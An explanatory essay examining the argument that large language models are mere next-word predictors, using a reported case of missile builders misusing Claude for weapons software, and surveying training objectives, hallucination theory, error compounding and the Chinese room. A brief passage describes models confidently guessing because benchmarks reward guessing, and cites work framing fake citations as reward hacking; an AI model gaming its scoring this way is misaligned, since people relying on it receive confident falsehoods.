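# Can AI Understand Weapons Engineering? The "Next Word Predictor" Argument and the Evidence

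## The argument and what its words mean

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, disclosed that people building missiles in northern Yemen had used Claude in place of human software engineers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the builders test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and the company had no evidence that they ever fielded a weapon. People often reply that such news cannot matter much, because a model like Claude only guesses the next word.

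The reply rests on a technical fact. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Tyler Austin Harper, writing in The Atlantic in June 2025, concluded that such systems work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another" and will never understand anything. The online magazine The Argument quoted him and disagreed. Its article *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* calls the next-word description "highbrow misinformation", meaning claims that are seldom strictly false but leave well-read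 people worse informed.

### The argument in four steps

People seldom write the whole argument down. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A large language model is a next-word predictor.
2. A next-word predictor does not understand anything.
3. Without understanding, nothing can contribute to weapons engineering.
4. So the worry that models will help people build weapons is misplaced, and so is the hope that they will help armed forces design them.

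Step 1 is a claim about how a machine works, and the evidence for it comes from how developers train and run these models. Hardly anyone rejects it outright. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts it as a description of the mechanism and objects only when people treat it as a full account of the product. Companies also train the model further and connect it to search engines, databases and other programs that return their results as new text. A column in *The Argument* goes further and denies that ChatGPT or Claude is simply a next-token predictor. A reader commented that the extra training merely shifts the probabilities, and that every model at every stage still predicts tokens. The reader is right about the output, but what that implies is a separate question.

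Step 2 raises most of the philosophical questions, and three kinds of evidence bear on it. The first is thought experiments, the best known being John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The second is brain research, because if human brains also work largely by prediction, then prediction does not by itself rule out understanding. The third is interpretability, the study of what a trained model's internal states represent and do. It matters here because, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the task a model is trained on reveals little about how the model performs it.

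Step 3 is about engineering, and no theory of mind will settle it. The relevant evidence is controlled tests of engineering work, recorded cases of people using models on weapons, and the history of how much weapons knowledge was ever passed on in writing. There is already one reason not to move too quickly from step 1 to a verdict on step 3. In an interview in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that the models of a year earlier would have been worse at weapons software than the current ones. The phrase "next-word predictor" fits both generations equally well, so we can't use the phrase to judge how capable a model is. Klein is talking about his own company's products, but the argument requires only that their ability changed, not that he is exactly right.

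Step 4 is a logical inference and needs no evidence of its own, but it is valid only if "understand" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3.

### Three senses of "understand"

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue that the two camps in this debate define "understand" differently. They ask the reader to imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every test anyone could devise but seems to have no experience of anything. Someone who says Z understands is using a functional definition, under which a system understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. Someone who says Z doesn't understand also requires consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system.

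The expert standard is so strict that most junior engineers would fail it, yet nobody says that they understand nothing. A more usable version of **functional understanding** is the ability to use, explain, apply and correct knowledge across new cases, whether or not anything is felt. **Conscious understanding** adds an experience of grasping something.

Several writers have tried to make the functional sense precise enough to test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, start from the observation that understanding is always of some subject, such as arithmetic or magnetism. They represent a subject as a large set of questions, with a score between 0 and 1 for each answer, and set two conditions for understanding it. The average score must reach a passing grade, say 0.7, and the chance of a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, must be negligible, say below 0.001.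 These conditions allow ordinary mistakes and answers of "I don't know". *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) instead proposes a teaching test, which a machine passes if it explains a theory to a student and a referee cannot tell the quality of its explanations from a human teacher's. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect, which makes it possible to cope with unfamiliar situations and work out what would have happened if things had been different. These accounts differ on whether to look inside the system, but none of them counts mere recitation as understanding.

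A third sense is **grounded understanding**, which requires grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about. Sceptics argue that text alone cannot supply this connection. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) compares training a model to learning a language by listening to the radio, which no human can do, and argues that one has to understand the world before one can understand language. The comparison is strongest against a system that has only ever received text, and weaker against one that receives photographs or that runs the code it has written and gets an error message back. Whether that sort of contact amounts to grounding is disputed.

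Writers mix these senses without noticing. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish-language survey, summarises the view of Emily Bender and her colleagues that language models are "stochastic parrots". On that view, a model chooses words by statistics, without regard to their meaning, and its answers are empty because it lacks consciousness and intentions. The first complaint is about grounding and the second is about consciousness, and neither is a claim that the answers are wrong.

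A footbridge shows how the senses differ. Suppose its beam is 10 metres long, rests freely on a support at each end, and carries an even load of 5 kilonewtons per metre. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load acts to bend the beam, is greatest at mid-span, where it equals wL²/8 (w is the load per metre and L the span). Here that is 5 × 10² / 8, or 62.5 kilonewton-metres.

Suppose a program returns 62.5. This shows very little, since the figure might come from a textbook. Now suppose a user doubles the span, and the program answers 250 and explains that the moment grows with the square of the length. When the user instead clamps both ends of the original beam rigidly, the program replaces the first formula with wL²/12, which gives about 41.7, because the largest moment is now at the supports. When the user gives the load in the wrong units, the program points out the error.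 This program has functional understanding of this small subject, or something very near it.

It may still have neither of the others. The program has never stood on a bridge or lifted a weight, and if the real supports have rusted it will not know unless somebody tells it. Nor do its answers reveal whether there is anything it is like to be the program. People can show the reverse pattern. A carpenter who has repaired footbridges for thirty years knows what a sagging beam is as well as anyone does and may be quite unable to calculate a moment. A student can have the vivid feeling of having got it and then use the wrong formula. (Goldstein and Stanovsky would deny the student even conscious understanding, since their definition requires the performance too.)

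If "understand" is meant in the conscious sense, step 2 is hard to refute, because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine. But step 3 then looks hopeless, since chess programs now beat every human player and nobody had to find out first whether they have experiences. In the functional sense, step 3 looks much better, because a system that cannot apply or correct its own results will make a poor engineer. But step 2 is then a forecast about performance, which has to be tested, and the fact that the system predicts tokens does not settle it. The argument seems strong largely because readers take "understand" in the conscious or grounded sense in step 2 and in the functional sense in step 3. A sceptic who wants the conclusion has to pick one sense and defend both steps in it.

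Even then, step 3 is too strong. Engineers have long looked up standard results in printed tables, which understand nothing. A more careful sceptic would say that the parts of the work that call for judgement require understanding. That claim is reasonable, but it leads to a more modest conclusion, that a model may be a useful tool for people who already know what they are doing. Anthropic's weapons-software cases fit that description, since the users already had the hardware and expertise in it.

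### What weapons engineering consists of

The grounded sense is the hardest to judge, because its force depends on how much of the work involves physical things. Here it helps to have a rough picture of what engineers do. They often draw the development of a complicated product as a letter V. Down the left arm they state what the whole product must do and break that down into requirements for each part. At the bottom they make the parts and write the software. Up the right arm they join everything together, testing each level against the requirements on the opposite side. Anthropic used this diagram to map the Yemen group's software work. In general terms the stages are these:

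| Stage | What engineers do | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the product must do, at what cost and under which rules, and divide this among the parts | Text |
| Analysis | Calculate loads, motion, heat and safety margins; compare designs | Text, mathematics and code |
| Software | Write and check the programs that run the product or help to design it | Code |
| Simulation | Run a mathematical model of the product under many conditions | Code, fed with measured data |
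| Manufacture | Obtain materials; make and assemble the parts | Workshop or factory, from written drawings and instructions |
| Testing | Operate the finished product, measure it and find out why it failed | Physical trials, with plans and data analysis in text and code |

Weapons engineering broadly resembles the engineering of aircraft or bridges, and much of the work is done on a computer. A language model can at least attempt anything in the table that consists of text or code, but it cannot machine a part. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, makes a similar distinction in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The team reports that models can write software but cannot yet make hardware, that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint,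 and that nothing replaces hardware tests when a system has to work reliably.

Four of the six stages happen mostly on a computer, but they don't necessarily account for two-thirds of the difficulty. A project with finished software can stall for years over a material nobody can buy or a joint nobody can make well. Some workshop skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The stages also depend on each other. A simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, so there is usually a simulation gap, a difference between how a design performs in simulation and as built hardware. The sceptic who cares about grounding has a good point here, but it applies only to certain stages and does not settle the question for the written ones.

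### Understanding, contributing and being trusted

Asking whether a system understands is different from asking whether it contributes to a project, which can be answered by comparing the project with and without the system. The difference is called uplift: how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other means available. The printed table contributes without understanding. Lin describes a medical case of the reverse, in which the model was able but its contribution depended on how people used it. In a randomised trial of 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 working alone beat that control group by 16 points. In a follow-up trial with the same cases and scoring, doctor and model assessed each case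 separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors now scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

A different kind of sceptic also denies uplift. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, read the Yemen case as a sign of things to come, because AI systems "democratize expertise and capability". A commenter replied that the work was at the level of a second-year undergraduate group project, with plenty of open-source software to start from, and that nobody needs AI for it. On this view, the model did the work but made no difference. Assessing that objection requires knowing what the same people could have done without the model, using public code, textbooks and hired help. The objection also fits poorly with the claim that models merely guess words, because if students can do the job from public material, then much of the necessary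 knowledge exists as text and code, where one would expect a language model to do well.

Whether to trust a system is a separate question, which depends on how often it fails, how bad the failures are, and whether anyone catches them in time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's second condition is more relevant here than their first. Let r be the chance of a ridiculous answer to any one question. To be 95% sure of getting through n questions without one, a user needs (1 − r)ⁿ to be at least 0.95. For 100 questions, r must be about 1 in 2,000 or lower, and for 1,000 questions, about 1 in 20,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the models of 2024 failed their test outside very narrow subjects. Models have improved since, but the same arithmetic applies, and a large engineering project involves many calculations. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a system can be left unsupervised.

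Beckmann and Queloz give another reason for caution. On their reading of the evidence, sophisticated mechanisms inside a model coexist with crude shortcuts. A model might apply a general principle to one problem and a superficial pattern to the next, in which case a correct answer is weaker evidence about the following answer than it would be with a person. Human engineers also make mistakes, so they check each other's calculations and test what they build. Much of the trust therefore rests on the procedure rather than on any one contributor. A model can be used in such a procedure without being reliable enough to work alone.

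This matters for step 4, which dismisses the worry and the hope together. The worry about misuse requires only that models contribute. A group that can try many times and tolerate failures might gain from a tool that is wrong half the time, as long as the group can test which answers are wrong. An armed force issuing a weapon to its own soldiers needs a far more reliable tool. Evidence that models occasionally make absurd errors could therefore refute the hope but leave most of the worry intact.

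## What next-word prediction does and does not rule out

How often a model goes wrong depends a good deal on what its training rewards. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rare one. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying together the probabilities that it gave to the tokens actually there yields its probability for the whole text:

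P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, xₙ is the last, and the bar means "given".

The training program scores each prediction by its loss, −ln P(correct token), where the correct token is the one the author wrote. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. The losses over a text add up to −ln of the product above, so lowering their sum is the same as making real texts more probable under the model.

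During training, a model might have to predict what follows "a ball dropped from rest falls for 3 seconds; its speed in m/s is about". Gravity adds roughly 9.8 m/s every second, so the answer is 29. A model that gives "29" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.00, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. A model could memorise this sentence, but other texts have the ball fall for 4 or 7 seconds, or drop a stone down a well, and one rule covers all of them with far fewer parameters than a list of answers. Training therefore rewards any process that produces the right answers, including calculating them from the physics.

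Training equally rewards any shortcut that scores as well on the same texts. The loss measures agreement with what authors wrote, and authors are sometimes careless. If 70% of them write "29" and 30% round gravity to 10 and write "30", a model gets the lowest average loss by giving the two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If most authors make the same mistake, it gets the lowest loss by repeating the mistake.

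### One token at a time

The product formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for every distribution over texts. Suppose a bridge inspector's reports read "beam holds" 60% of the time, "beam fails" 10% and "cable holds" 30%. A next-word predictor can reproduce these frequencies exactly by opening with "beam" 70% of the time and "cable" 30%, following "beam" with "holds" six times in seven, and always following "cable" with "holds". In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, because it works for any distribution imaginable.

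The inspector may have calculated for an hour before writing those two words. To match the reports on bridges that nobody has inspected yet, a predictor needs something that serves the same purpose as the calculation, and producing one word at a time doesn't prevent it from having that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (three of the four work at OpenAI). They argue that, statistically, it matters little that a model works like autocomplete, since people also speak one word after another.

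The identity guarantees only that some predictor would do the job, and a given program may be incapable of being that predictor. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. In both "She was completely out of ___ mind" and "He was completely out of ___ mind," those two words are "out of," so the model has no basis for choosing between "her" and "his" and must be wrong at least half the time. Trigram models and current models are both next-word predictors, but they differ in how much text they can take into account and how much computation they can do on it.

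Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. That fixed number is a real limit. A calculation with many steps that depend on one another may need more of them than there are layers. The model can get round this by writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, depending on how many tokens of working the model may write for an input of length n:

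| Tokens of working | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that yield to a fixed number of parallel stages. It cannot reliably follow a machine that changes state with every input, such as a combination lock |
| About log n | Hardly more. It still cannot decide in general whether one-way links connect two points of a network |
| Proportional to n | It can follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
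| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of "tractable" |

The "cannot" entries rest on conjectures that nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive entries assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a polynomial number of steps would often take too much computation to be practical. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar later result for models with limited numerical precision.

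Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Part of the difficulty is that the models receive the word as chunks such as "EEP" rather than separate letters. So a sceptic is right that a model has trouble when it must answer a long problem at once, but here R1 got the right answer by producing one token after another.

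### When training on the next token fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a better argument for the sceptic. A model generating text reads its own earlier output, but in training it reads the correct answer so far and only has to supply the next piece. Seeing that much of the correct answer can keep the model from learning what the training was meant to teach.

A puzzle demonstrates a limit of training on next-word prediction. Several arms, each a chain of numbered points, extend from a hub. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, along with the numbers of the hub and of a goal at the tip of one arm, and has to write the path from hub to goal. The puzzle is easy to solve by starting at the goal and working back. During training, though, the model is given the true path up to each point, so it can fill in nearly every number by looking up the next link in the list. Only the first step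 away from the hub requires knowing where the path is going. Once the model has learned to look up the next link, it learns nothing more about that first step from the rest of the path.

The models fitted up to 200,000 training puzzles perfectly but did no better on new ones than picking an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about one time in five. This happened with a small transformer trained from scratch, with OpenAI's older GPT-2 Large and with Mamba, which has a different architecture. To confirm the cause, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first step, and the models almost always followed that arm to its end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

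*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure appears with as few as two arms. This is a shortcoming of the training objective, and engineering has problems with a similar structure. For example, a report often states the chosen dimension on its first page and puts the calculations that justify it in an appendix.

But even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to hub, and they were still predicting the next token. Hiding the correct path during training, so that the models had to predict all of it from the list of links, also worked on some of the easier graphs, though in most cases the models failed to fit even the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that their result does not contradict earlier work in which hard problems became learnable once the training text included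 the intermediate steps before the answer. They conjecture that the failure extends to richer tasks, such as planning the plot of a story, but they did not test this. The experiment shows that next-token training can miss an easy solution, but gives no reason to think that it usually does.

### What post-training changes

A base model, one trained only to predict text, is awkward to use because it may not answer a question. It continues the text, and on the internet a question is often followed by something other than an answer. For her column in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, with a tale about the papers of a Mrs Taylor.

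Developers therefore train the model further. They usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model sees many examples of requests followed by good responses. The loss is the same as before, so the model is still learning to predict text, but now from examples chosen for their quality.

Reinforcement learning changes the goal itself. The model writes a complete answer, and a score comes back from a human rater, from another model that imitates human raters, or from an automatic test such as running the code. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the expected score:

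maximise E[R(y)], where y is an answer written by the model and R(y) is its score

Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model. This formula doesn't include the next word an author wrote. Suppose the falling-ball question came from a worksheet, and the base model gives a 60% chance to continuing with another question, 30% to "29" and 10% to a wrong number. If only the right answer earns a point, training pushes the probability of "29" towards 100%, however unusual that answer was in the original text. Similarly, if most people get a programming problem wrong, the most likely continuation is a faulty program, but a working program gets the highest score. Training still starts from what the model learned from ordinary text, and a model that never produces a working program gets no score to learn from.

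The change is visible in OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated. For example, answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards the match was clearly worse. A base model's probability is a forecast of what comes next in a text, but after reinforcement learning it is closer to a tendency to act, shaped by what earned reward.

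### Harper, Piper and Alexander

Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by" guessing which word is likely to follow. Guessing the next word is a fair description of what a base model does, but a poor one of a model after reinforcement learning, for the reason just given. Harper's conclusion depends on the claim that models don't think, and nothing in the mechanism supports that claim. One could also assign probabilities to the words in the inspector's reports, even though the inspector was thinking when writing them.

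Piper replied that prediction is only the first stage of training and that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages. Her experiment can't show how much the later stages contribute. It compared a small, old base model, which she admits is weak, with current products, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from those of size and years of progress. She also argues that a model that could only produce the most likely text couldn't write something surprising on request. But a model that predicts conversations well would also predict surprising text after a request for it.

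The reader who objected that tuned models still predict tokens added that almost all the information is in the base model anyway. The point about information may well be right, and it is a useful correction to Piper. The objection itself is true if a "predictor" is anything that outputs probabilities for the next token, but by the product formula any source of text fits that definition, so the objection rules nothing out. If a "predictor" is something that aims at the likeliest text, the objection would rule out a good deal, but it stops being true once reinforcement learning starts.

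Piper and the reader also compared their experiences. Piper had Claude modify a video game, and it fixed a crash after reading the error message in a screenshot. The reader had asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a program, spent a long time tracking down subtle bugs, and judged the result break-even at best. Both accounts may be accurate, and calling Claude a "next-token predictor" would not have helped anyone guess either outcome.

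In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a next-word predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, which explains why we have brains that can do sums, but a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers and rules, not sex. Similarly, he argues, training on prediction shaped a language model's machinery, but that machinery may do something quite different from estimating which word is likely. He cites an Anthropic study of how Claude decides where to break a line, which found elaborate geometry where one might have expected word statistics. He adds that, according to the theory of predictive processing, human brains also learn largely by predicting, so if prediction ruled out thought, it would rule out human thought too.

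Alexander's analogy succeeds as an objection to inferring a model's inner process from its training goal, but it does much less to show that the inner process is any good. Evolution also produced moths that circle lamps until they die, because a rule that worked well enough in the past took fewer resources than an accurate picture of the night sky. Alexander says that the structures inside both brains and models look like "good, normal thinking", but that is a factual claim his analogy cannot establish. The defensible version of the argument, stated by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, is that being a next-token predictor does not decide whether a system is intelligent.

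The slogan is still useful without the word "just", because what a training process rewards gives some indication of where the resulting models will fail. For example, the models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on next-word prediction had trouble finding the first step of a path.

### Why models state falsehoods

Language models also confidently state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

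Their explanation starts from a simpler task, that of telling valid statements from errors. Mix equal numbers of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, and use a base model as the judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often judges wrongly, it must also often write false statements, because it is giving them too much probability. In symbols:

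error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since a person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and the next-token loss keeps it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities. So a base model that misjudges 10% of such statements will get nearly 20% or more wrong when it writes them.

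A model trained to predict the next word should make more errors on facts that follow no pattern. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Engineering includes both kinds of knowledge. A model that has learned the rule for a beam's bending moment can apply it to a beam no one has described, but it should look up the measured strength of one supplier's batch of steel, which is more like a birthday.

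Kalai and colleagues stress that their argument does not depend on predicting words one at a time. A system that produced whole pages at once would face the same pressure to hallucinate if it fitted the distribution of text equally well. On their account, then, guessing the next word is not what causes hallucination.

They also deny that hallucination is inevitable. A database with a calculator attached, which answers what it can and otherwise returns "I don't know", never hallucinates. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. Both claims can be true as long as failing to answer does not count as stating a falsehood.

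Developers use post-training partly to remove falsehoods, but some survive it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are tested. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a required confidence t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, by answering, so it does better to abstain.

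Parts of the theory need more evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but do not separate them by experiment. *Innovation* (2026) notes an oddity in an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the source the training documents come from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that is not in Wikipedia, even something true, such as a correct calculation for a new bridge. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones, but it still assumes that all the training text is valid, so its error rates are a minimum.

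### Do small errors add up to failure?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has the best-known mathematical argument against language models. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called models that write token by token "doomed". He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e at 1%, an answer of 200 tokens has only about a 13% chance of being right. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which he grants that training can make e smaller but says that it cannot eliminate the problem.

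The algebra is correct, but as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out, it relies on the doubtful assumptions that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that no error can be corrected.

A constant per-token error rate e is implausible because most tokens in an answer are easy. Once a model has written "kilonewton-", the next token is hardly in doubt. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that mistakes concentrate in a small number of key tokens, where the answer could go more than one way. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 of these, each with a 1% chance of error, and almost no chance of error in the rest. The chance of success is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of error, it would be about 1 in 23,000.

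The chance of a perfect solution also depends on whether errors are independent. For the same average error rate at each step, errors that cluster leave more runs with none at all. In the extreme case with a 5% rate, one run in twenty is wrong at every step and the other nineteen are perfect, so the success rate is 95% however long the puzzle is. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies a 5% error rate to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where seven discs take 127 moves and the formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a 0.15% chance of a perfect solution. It calls this an upper bound because one error makes the next more likely. But if 5% is the average rate at each step, that clustering would raise the chance above 0.15%.

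The chance of getting a long calculation right depends mostly on how often errors are caught and repaired. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of a correct result is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A check after each step that catches and repairs nine in ten errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5% and raises the chance of a correct result to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. With a check that catches only half the errors, the chance is 60%. For 100 steps, it is 0.6% with no checks and 61% with the nine-in-ten check, so compounding errors, which LeCun worries about, become a problem again as projects get longer unless the checks or the steps also improve. The same figures hold for a human engineer who gets 95% of steps right.

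In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one contributor notes that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest wrapping the model in a program that verifies each step and backtracks when it finds a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a formal version of the decline in quality, but it assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier error.

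An uncorrected mistake, however, can do more harm than LeCun's formula implies, because it becomes part of the model's input for later steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) roughly models the failure rate at step t as q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate at the first step and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q is 5% and c is 0.1, the rate reaches about 31% by the twentieth step. These values are illustrative, since nobody has fitted this formula to data.

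The quality of the checks therefore matters more than the model writing one token at a time, and that quality varies with the kind of work. A program with a syntax error will not run, and a sum with mismatched units is easy to spot. A misremembered material strength is harder to catch, because every later calculation can be consistent with it, and so can a simulation that uses the same number.

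## Thought experiments about understanding language

An engineer who reads that a steel beam is weaker than a pine beam of the same size will suspect a misprint, because they know what steel and pine are. Several well-known thought experiments are meant to show that a program working only with words lacks this kind of knowledge, however good its answers. The most famous is decades older than large language models and doesn't involve predicting the next word.

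### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. Current models can handle subtler cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes them inferring that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be highly regarded.

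Some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for which characters to hand back in response to which others. The rules identify characters only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

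The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Running a program means manipulating symbols by rules that refer only to their form.
2. A person could carry out any such program for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that this person lacks.
4. So running a program, whichever program it is, is not enough for understanding.

In Searle's terms, a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning). He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. But he claims that thinking depends on what the brain's biology does, just as lactation and photosynthesis depend on their own biological processes. He argues that a computer simulation of thinking therefore doesn't produce thought, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

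Searle's argument does not depend on how a program was made, so it gives no reason to single out next-word predictors. Searle accepts that it applies equally to a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces that program with a man opening and closing valves on a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. On his view, no discovery about the inner workings of a language model could show that its program gives it understanding.

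The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle argues, and neither would the system, because it would now be just a part of him. But a whole can lack a property that one of its parts has. A car isn't round, for example, although its wheels are. Searle also says that a Chinese subsystem inside the man would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Yet if someone asked it in Chinese why the customer was angry, it would mention the burned hamburger, because Searle has stipulated that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. He replies that inferring understanding from good answers begs the question. That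 is fair, but his own denial rests on little more than the intuition that the man and his papers do not understand.

Searle's conclusion may seem obvious because people picture a small rulebook. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation per second, without sleep, the man in the room would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle, but few people have reliable intuitions about a process of that size.

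The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle points out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols and the symbols he produces move the arms, though he doesn't know either of these things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because the right causal chain connects the two. On such a theory, the robot's symbols might refer to things even if the man inside doesn't know about the chain. A model that receives photographs as numbers is much like the robot, so people will disagree about it for the same reasons.

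One can also accept only part of Searle's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

### Block's lookup table

Searle leaves open what is in his rulebook, whereas Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) specifies exactly how its machine works. Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one and prints its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

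Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

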